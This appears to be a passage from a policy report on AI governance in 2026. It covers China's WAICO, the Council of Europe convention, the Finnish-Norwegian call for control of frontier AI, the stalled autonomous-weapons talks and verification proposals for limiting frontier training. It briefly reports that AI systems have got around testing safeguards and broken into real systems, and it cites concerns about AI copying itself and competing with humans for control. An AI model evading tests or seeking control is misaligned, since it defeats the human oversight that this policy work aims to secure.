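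Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia are among the Asian members. These groups account for 28 of the 29 countries, so at most one member belongs to the EU or the G7.

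WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The report mentions no power to test models, inspect data centres or issue binding rules. It also doesn't include a voting rule. WAICO would be quite different if each state had one vote than if the host, as the largest funder, made the decisions.

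Chinese authorities announced related measures at an AI conference in Shanghai that opened the next day. China's economic planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. Earlier in July, at an ITU summit in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy had invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods of evaluating AI models. This is China's most concrete offer on safety so far, but it would not oblige any developer to use the shared methods or to act on a bad result.

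Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build alternative institutions for AI governance. That seems to describe what China wants, although the UN does not publicly treat the new organisation as a rival, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

### The European convention and the September declaration

The only international treaty that sets binding rules on AI came from the Council of Europe, which also produced the Budapest Convention. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day. Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to those three values and consider banning uses incompatible with them. They need not apply the convention to national security, and it does not limit how capable a model may be.

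It also has the entry rule that developing countries disliked in the Budapest Convention, which lets any existing party veto most newcomers from outside Europe. Eleven non-members, including Japan, Mexico and Uruguay, helped write this treaty, so the drafting was more open than in the 1990s. But no African government was among them, and Russia can repeat its complaint about "clubs of countries" almost unchanged.

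A declaration that Finland and Norway led in September 2026 goes much further on safety, but binds nobody. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Governments should develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should also "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. (Verification is the means by which the parties to an agreement check that the others comply.)

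The first 22 signatories were leaders from 20 countries, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and the president of the European Commission. Most were European, but South Africa, Kenya, Singapore, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also signed. Russia, China, the United States, India, Brazil, Britain, France and Japan did not. Four days later 26 countries had joined, but not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). These two countries, which together hold about 90 per cent of the largest AI supercomputers' computing power, are therefore outside the one initiative that asks for limits on frontier models.

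The memberships overlap more than the rhetoric suggests:

| Initiative | Participants | Legal force | What it asks for on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 29 states, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan | A treaty that sets up an organisation | A general aim that AI be safe |
| Council of Europe convention | Mostly European states; the United States signed | Binding on states that ratify | Assessment of risks to rights, democracy and the rule of law |
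| Finnish-Norwegian declaration | 26 countries by 25 September 2026, including Kazakhstan, South Africa and Germany | None | Testing before release, incident reports, perhaps an institution |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the United States, the EU and Kazakhstan | None | Nothing on limits; it concerns supply chains |

Kazakhstan appears in three of the four, and it also sponsored Russia's cybercrime resolution in 2019. Like India, it decides issue by issue, and a government that does this loses little by joining everything, as long as the things it joins don't conflict with each other.

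### Cybercrime again, or diplomacy for development?

Some of Russia's conduct resembles the start of the cybercrime campaign, when a modest resolution in 2018 came a year before the request for a treaty. The 2026 draft is also modest, but according to RAPSI, its purpose is to review the panel and the Dialogue in an intergovernmental format, meaning in a text that governments negotiate among themselves. The Dialogue is open to companies, scientists and campaigners. If Russia brings the resolution back every year, as it did with information security from 1998, governments will get into the habit of settling AI questions in a forum where those groups cannot take part. On this reading, the EU's complaint that the text gets ahead of the 2027 review makes sense.

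The contents fit the other reading better. No reported provision would help a government find or punish its critics. The G77 has long made the same requests for technology, training and a larger voice, and governments put capacity building first in the Geneva consultations without prompting from Moscow. The draft creates no new body and starts no treaty talks. European governments also use the vague phrase "digital sovereignty", mostly when they worry about American cloud companies.

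Russia's concessions don't show whether it wants only a development text or has larger aims. A government that wanted only a development text would soften its draft to win votes, but Russia and its partners also softened the code of conduct in 2015 and the cybercrime draft in 2017 while keeping their larger aims. Russia's talk of equality among states is also consistent with either reading.

Russia and China are making their demands about content in Vienna, in their proposals for a protocol to the cybercrime convention. Both proposals would add crimes involving AI, so the campaign to control information has reached AI through criminal law. In New York and Shanghai, the same two governments are offering poorer countries access to AI and a seat in the talks. This is ordinary diplomacy, but it also earns goodwill they may need when the protocol comes to a vote. No document shows that they planned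 to divide the work this way, and different ministries may simply be pursuing their own subjects.

WAICO, China's organisation, has even less in common with the cybercrime campaign. Russia wanted rules that would bind its opponents, so it needed a universal forum and a majority in it, whereas WAICO can operate with only the states that join. China probably wants it as much to sell its technology and set standards as to govern AI, and Pax Silica serves a similar purpose for the United States.

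Western governments also voted no for reasons beyond the text. Most of the draft's reported content resembles wording they accepted in the consensus resolutions of 2024, and Canada described its objections as mainly procedural. Their suspicion rests largely on the sponsor's record. Given what happened between 2018 and 2019, voting no was a reasonable precaution, but to Mexico or Cuba it can look like a refusal to discuss development. A Russian draft in autumn 2027 that asked for a negotiating committee would confirm Western suspicions, and by then the second Dialogue will have met and its mandate will have run out.

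## Who kept the autonomous weapons talks from becoming a treaty negotiation, and how?

The UN's panel and Dialogue on AI cover only civilian uses. Governments discuss AI weapons in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty on conventional arms. In November 2026, most of that treaty's members seem to have wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Russia stopped them by refusing to consent, first to the agenda and then to the word "negotiate". The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. Because the treaty's members decide by consensus, any one of the three could have blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

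### Thirteen years of talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties, restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Its main text is mostly general, and the bans and limits are in five protocols, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol.

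An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. One example is a drone that picks its own target after launch, rather than being steered by a pilot over a video link. Activists say a few autonomous drones have already struck targets in conflict zones, though armies do not yet use them widely.

The parties held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group has met every year since, and different governments have slowed its work at different times. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban* reported that Russia and a few others kept the talks from moving to a higher level in November 2018. The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the states that blocked progress towards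 binding rules at the December 2021 review conference. In *Road to nowhere*, Acheson (2022) complained that the group had dropped most of the substance from a draft the majority supported. Acheson works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban.

In 2023 the parties gave the group the carefully ambiguous task of formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025, meeting report). A government could therefore help write the text without accepting that it would become a treaty.

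In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. By August 2026, more than 70 had said so, 66 of them CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after the United States and Russia had heavily weakened it.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

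Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the review conference of 16 to 20 November for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia's first objection was to the rules on when observers could speak. Because it wanted new limits, two smaller CCW meetings the week before the conference, on mines and explosive remnants, had ended without adopting their agendas.

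The observers include campaign groups, but Russia's real target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and often uses its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day, have them speak "in a non-politicised manner", and let any single party end the slot by alleging a breach. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States, Britain and Panama also objected. Similar Russian conditions forced the annual meeting into informal mode in November 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024).

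On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the review conference's agenda. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. On Tuesday, Pakistan's delegation said the conference faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

The most detailed account of the following days is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and he relies partly on unnamed diplomats for what happened behind closed doors. His record of the wording shows how the mandate shrank:

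| When | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument, presumed to be a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
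| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2:00 text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The compromise, which delegates announced at about 4:30, omitted both phrases.

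Russia therefore forced the last concessions, but Russia was not solely to blame. The majority had already given up the binding status to win over both Russia and the United States.

### What the compromise commits states to

The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft provisions, and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties will have to make that choice by consensus. In the meantime, no state has to stop developing, buying or using autonomous weapons.

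The new mandate requires the group to produce an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate asked only for elements of one, and it sets a new deadline. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule made a treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the result. The old mandate expired in 2026, so without an agreement the CCW would have had no talks on the subject, which is probably why the treaty's supporters accepted so little.

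The Chinese edition of the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that 128 countries had agreed to start work on an instrument regulating autonomous weapons. It quoted the disappointed campaigners but did not mention Russia's opposition.

### The objectors' reasons

Russia says the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, so no new treaty is needed. It also wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Supporters of a treaty answer that the drafters of the law of war did not have in mind a machine that decides whom to attack. The law forbids attacking civilians with any weapon, but it does not settle how much control a commander must keep over a system that chooses its own targets. Russia also has an obvious interest in avoiding limits on drones, which matter a great deal in the war it is fighting.

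The United States disagreed with Russia about the observers but shared its opposition to a treaty. It has preferred voluntary norms under presidents of both parties, and in 2021 the Biden administration proposed a non-binding code of conduct. American officials have argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. This is a serious argument, but it supports binding rules at least as well as voluntary ones.

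Israel also went to Geneva reluctant to accept binding rules, according to NPR. In earlier sessions it argued, much as the United States did, that existing law is enough and that the technology may help armies comply with it.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it told the expert group it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its 2022 working paper then defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly, as those that are lethal, act without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what humans expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon it cannot switch off, so a ban in these terms would barely constrain China.

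Løvold, NPR, JURIST and ABC News all name Russia and the United States as obstacles in November, and none of them mentions China. China may have been willing to accept negotiations, or it may have let other countries object. A month earlier, a Chinese official had called for stronger multilateral arms control at the UN (China Daily, *China urges stronger arms control cooperation*, 2026), but a government can say that and still want a treaty that doesn't restrict its own weapons.

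### How many states wanted a treaty?

Almost all the figures on support for a binding instrument come from Stop Killer Robots, which has an interest in showing broad support, and they measure different things. The campaign counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument, and its director said in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) that only about a dozen oppose one. Halfway through the review conference, the campaign counted 98 states. JURIST describes these as "supporting or open to" negotiating, which is a looser test than supporting a binding instrument.

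Even so, if all 98 of the treaty's supporters were CCW parties and all 128 parties had voted, they would have had 12 more votes than the 86 required under the two-thirds rule that governed the cybercrime talks. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a two-thirds majority was not enough to open treaty negotiations.

### How one state can use procedure against the rest

The CCW requires consensus on the agenda and the rules of procedure as well as on the result, so a state can refuse to let a meeting begin until it gets something unrelated to the subject, as Russia did over the observers. In many other forums, the members would settle such a dispute by vote. The Geneva conference lasts only five days, so a lost day cannot be recovered.

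Supporters of a treaty also need an agreement by the final night, while the objector is content without one, so the supporters make every concession. Each concession then becomes the starting point for the next round. Earlier in the year, Belgium's delegation had warned the expert group against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, according to WILPF, the league for which Acheson works.

Repeated obstruction also wears down the forum. By late 2025 it was hard to find a government willing to preside over the review conference, and the Eastern European group gave up its turn to nominate one (Reaching Critical Will, 2025).

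Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW began as an aspiration and has gradually become a requirement. Other governments have used that requirement too. In 2011 the United States, backed by Russia and China, wanted a CCW protocol letting armies keep many of their cluster munitions. The protocol failed because about fifty states refused their consent, preferring the complete ban they had already agreed elsewhere. Western governments have likewise relied on consensus to keep Russia's information security convention off the UN's agenda.

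### Taking the question to the General Assembly

The General Assembly can open treaty talks by simple majority, as it did for Russia's cybercrime convention over 60 votes against. Its First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons three times in a row by very wide margins:

| Year | Yes | No | Abstained | Voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
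| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

China abstained in 2023. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and then changed sides.

These resolutions asked for reports and consultations and encouraged the Geneva talks. None started a treaty negotiation, so a yes vote committed governments to little, and some that voted yes still think the CCW is the right place for a treaty because the main military powers belong to it. Support for a negotiating mandate in New York would be lower. But a mandate would need only a simple majority, and the campaign's 130 supporters would be enough for two-thirds even if all 193 members voted.

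The Assembly has adopted a treaty that failed to reach consensus before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. A few days later the treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

### Leaving the forum altogether

Governments that want a treaty can also write one among themselves, outside the UN. Just before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare such a "parallel process" for autonomous weapons. Her models were the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, both of which followed failures in the CCW.

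In 1996 a CCW review conference tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada invited the governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa that October and challenged them to come back within about a year to sign one. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The others refused, and the United States, which had no veto, stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

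Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2006. It gathered 46 governments in Oslo the following February, and 107 adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

| Treaty | How its supporters got round the block | Parties, roughly | Main powers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines (1997) | Separate conference | 160 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
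| Cluster munitions (2008) | Separate conference | 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Arms trade (2013) | Vote in the General Assembly | 115 | United States, Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Conference set up by the General Assembly | Over 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### What it costs when the military powers stay out

The landmine ban is the strongest case for going ahead without the military powers. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost ended. The United States never joined, yet it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but joined it in 2020. Once most governments have settled on a rule, a state that stayed out may change its behaviour, or even its position on the treaty.

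The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of that influence. Russia, which has joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, has used both weapons on a large scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, because they did not want to face Russia without a weapon that Russia was using. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty as well. A ban that only some states accept is a burden on those states, especially the ones with a hostile neighbour that has not accepted it.

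An autonomous weapons treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would have this problem from the start, and it would leave out several of the leading developers. Governments on Russia's border would have little reason to ratify it, regardless of how they voted at the UN.

A treaty without Russia could still help limit who else gets the weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, for criminal groups as well as armies. Parties could outlaw production and sale on their own territory and refuse to export parts, none of which requires Moscow's consent. These measures would work better against small buyers than against large armies, though the parts are ordinary commercial electronics, which are much harder to police than mines.

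The supporters also have to decide when to leave the CCW talks. As long as the expert group is meeting, a hesitant government can say it prefers to wait for 2028, and the compromise gives it two more years to say so. Canada and Norway, by contrast, moved within months of the CCW's failures, when nobody could claim that the existing forum was about to produce an agreement.

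## How much do cybercrime and internet precedents tell us about an AI safety agreement?

The cybercrime and internet texts dealt with what people may say online, when police may read their messages and who runs the network. They did not require governments to give up something they were building. Proposals in the autonomous weapons talks would have required that, and Russia, the United States and Israel resisted. An AI safety agreement would probably contain both kinds of clause, so the cybercrime and internet record should be a good guide to clauses on speech, policing and network control, but a bad guide to clauses that limit what governments build.

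### What the proposals ask for

The most complete draft is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which thinks that AI much smarter than people at every mental task would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their draft measures a training run by how many arithmetic operations it uses:

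- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring.
- Below 10²², there are no restrictions on scale.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so Chinese and American companies have already exceeded this limit. The draft also bans anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. It restricts some AI research too, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement.

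*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 that spell out enforcement. Two are from Scher's group, one is from Anthony Aguirre, and the other five are from Al Ramiah, Miotti, Wasil, Harack and Baker, each with colleagues. Many of the measures recur with small variations. Other plans borrow directly from nuclear treaties. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Belfield wants an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty with mutual verification.

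| Element | What a government would accept | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | A ceiling on operations, or official approval before a large run | Scher and colleagues; Miotti, Aguirre and Harack want approval |
| Chip tracking | A register of where advanced chips are | Seven of the eight proposals |
| Inspectors | Officials from outside working in its data centres | Seven of the eight proposals |
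| Testing before release | Mandatory tests and independent evaluation | The Finnish-Norwegian declaration of September 2026 |
| Incident reports | Telling other governments about serious failures | The Finnish-Norwegian declaration |

Some of these proposals depend on technology that is not ready, such as chips that reliably record their own use. No government backs any of the researchers' drafts, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not exist. But interest has spread beyond campaigners. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue on AI to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification.

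### Why the old disputes would come back

If governments negotiated any part of an AI safety agreement at the UN, many of the negotiators would be the diplomats who already handle cyber issues. Egriselda López, for example, chairs the cybersecurity forum and co-chaired the first AI Dialogue, and small missions send the same diplomat to both. Russia's dispute over observers held up the cybercrime rules of procedure in January 2026 and the weapons conference in November, and Russia would have no reason to drop it in AI safety talks. Companies and independent researchers know much more than diplomats about testing AI models, so excluding them would do more damage in those talks than it did in the cybercrime talks.

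Sovereignty would be a harder issue for an AI safety agreement than it was for the cybercrime treaties. Russia spent two decades objecting to the Budapest Convention's rule on police access to data stored abroad. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to chips, at least at first. A government that objected to the Budapest rule could make a stronger sovereignty argument against these inspections.

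The dispute over harmful content could also return through an AI safety agreement's testing requirements. China's 2023 initiative on AI governance covers disinformation as well as human control of AI. Chinese rules already require companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, and require the output to reflect "core socialist values". If an agreement required "safety testing" without defining it, China could plausibly say that it already complied, and Russia could ask for a test of whether a model spreads what it calls false news. This is a prediction from past behaviour, and neither government has proposed such a clause for an AI safety agreement.

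### Where AI differs

The cybercrime treaty began with 79 votes, most of them from countries with little influence over the technology. Votes count for less when the subject is the most capable AI models, because the United States and China hold most of the computing power, and a General Assembly majority could not compel the few companies that supply the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, one Taiwanese company makes almost all the advanced logic chips, and two South Korean companies and one American company make the fast memory.

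A ceiling on training also doesn't regulate speech, and it wouldn't help a government suppress its opponents, which was the test used for the earlier texts. Other parts of the package fail that test, because governments would have to monitor data centres, keep track of researchers and interview them, and ban some publications. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence. That argument depends on their forecast, and it doesn't help a Chinese or Russian researcher whose government uses the agreement as a reason to watch them.

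Ginsburg argues that authoritarian leaders want international law that helps them stay in office. An AI system that nobody controls threatens a ruling party at least as much as it threatens an elected government. Russia and the West never agreed on what the danger was in information security, but they could agree that losing control of AI is dangerous.

A shared fear doesn't lead to an agreement, though, if each side also thinks that whoever develops advanced AI first will dominate the other. Stanford University's AI100 project concluded in November 2026 that Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a contest they must win, according to Kommersant. The project also found that years of talks on AI safety had produced no progress, and that rules are possible only if the two countries cooperate.

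An agreement between two governments would have no voting rule to fight over, no African Group and no observers. Russia could not block it the way it blocked the weapons mandate. But Scher and colleagues estimate that a US–China halt would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

### What authoritarian states have accepted in arms control

Arms control is the better comparison for limits on capability, and its record is mixed.

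| Treaty | What authoritarian parties gave up | Inspections | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation (1968) | Iran, North Korea and many others renounced nuclear weapons | IAEA inspectors at declared nuclear sites | Most complied; Iraq hid a programme, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Biological weapons (1972) | The Soviet Union renounced them entirely | None | It secretly built the largest programme in history |
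| Intermediate-range missiles (1987) | The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, the United States 846 | At bases and at the gates of missile plants | The United States accused Russia of a breach in 2014 and withdrew in 2019 |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, among others, renounced them | At declared stockpiles and chemical plants | Russia destroyed its declared 40,000 tonnes; Syria used sarin and chlorine after joining |

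Authoritarian governments will sign binding limits, and some will let foreign inspectors verify compliance. One would not expect this from the information treaties, in which Russia mainly sought to restrict others.

The non-proliferation treaty came about because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany and a dozen other countries. They submitted identical drafts in August 1967, while arming opposite sides in Vietnam. They gave up little, since the treaty let them and three others keep their weapons and required inspections only for everyone else. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) notes that such control by an international body had no precedent, and attributes it to how strongly governments believed in the danger of nuclear war. An AI agreement that the United States and China imposed on others would resemble this treaty,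 but one that limited both of them would be harder to reach and closer to the missile treaty.

For forty years the Soviet Union rejected on-site arms inspections as spying. Mikhail Gorbachev changed the policy, and under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty each side could keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. Good terms alone did not bring about this change. It took a leader who wanted to cut military spending and repair relations with the West, and Vladimir Putin does not share those aims. His government denies the breach of the treaty that the United States alleged in 2014. When Washington announced its withdrawal, it also complained that the treaty did not bind China.

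Western governments have also backed away from inspections. In 1987, after the Soviet side accepted the idea of inspecting any suspicious site, American officials dropped their demand for it because they did not want Soviet inspectors in American defence plants. The US law that implements the chemical weapons treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the biological weapons treaty, partly to protect company secrets. Most of the largest AI data centres are American, so American reluctance might be as big an obstacle as Chinese or Russian secrecy.

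### The Soviet germ programme and hidden data centres

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business but developed biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

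A data centre that trains a prohibited AI model looks like one that runs permitted models, just as a vaccine plant can look like a weapons plant. Scher and colleagues find some reassurance in how few people can do advanced AI research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, because other governments could interview them or hear from them as whistleblowers. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands, and Western governments had little firm knowledge of its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Five of the eight proposals include protection for whistleblowers, which would help much less in a country where the security service can reach a whistleblower's family.

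AI chips are easier to find than germs, at least in large numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The limit in Scher's draft is 16 chips, about 600 times lower. Inspectors would have to find clusters between those sizes through sales records and informants. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the others to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners.

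New chips are less of a problem because few factories can make them. The most important factories are in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which China opposes admitting to international bodies. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA either, but the agency inspects its reactors under an arrangement that also involves the United States. China would be the harder case as its chip industry grows. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks that industry is "probably many years behind", so for now a register that covered only factories outside China would include most of the best chips.

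### What China and Russia have said about catastrophic risk

China has acknowledged the dangers of AI in official texts. It signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024 lists the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. Xi Jinping said in Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. In Shenzhen two months later, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*,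 2026).

China's actions on AI safety have fallen short of its statements. It declined to sign the ministerial statement at the follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024. Its licensing of AI services mainly checks content, and none of the documents above limits how capable a model may be. Chinese companies also publish many of their models' weights, the numbers needed to run them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this open-source AI as a way for Beijing to court other countries. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a strict rule on testing before release would threaten one of China's best diplomatic offers.

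There is also reason to discount Xi's caution, because China is behind and the side that is behind gains the most if both slow down. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. For the same reason, Trump's hostility to limits is unsurprising. Chinese commentators make the reverse argument, that Washington asked for AI talks because it fears China is gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Each side can explain away the other's interest in safety, and this can do damage even if the explanation is wrong.

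Russia has talked far more about access to AI than about losing control of it. Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and in 2023 that since nobody could stop its development, Russia should try to lead it. Russia did not take part in the Bletchley summit. Its UN resolution of November 2026 sets no limit on any system. Russia has taken a clear position on binding limits only in the weapons talks, where it refused them.

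A ceiling on training would do Russia little direct harm, because Russia builds none of the leading models. Russia might even benefit if the leaders were held back. But it would give something up by admitting foreign inspectors or accepting any rule that covered military systems. Russia will therefore most likely use its veto to bargain where agreement requires consensus, and stay out where it has no veto.

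### Washington, Beijing and Moscow in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment two years earlier, but Russia had not.

Trump and Xi agreed to launch a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Officials held the first round in September, and during Xi's visit to Washington that month the governments announced another for November, along with a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical,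 but the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The Chinese text uses "AI", although the White House said both leaders had agreed on Trump's term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

The sentence announcing the channel does not specify what counts as an incident, who must report it or how fast. Both governments would benefit from defining "incident" narrowly, because reporting a failure reveals their systems' capabilities to a rival.

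The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, this time with Putin. Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, had reported on 11 November that the three governments were negotiating an agenda on AI in the nuclear sphere. Their declaration reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but sets no date for it. Its other reported commitments concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, not AI. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

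The next day Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope unclear, because he applied the rule to "any military decisions" at one point and only to "major" operations at another. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the rule would work. Without that explanation, a person who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds could arguably count as "involved".

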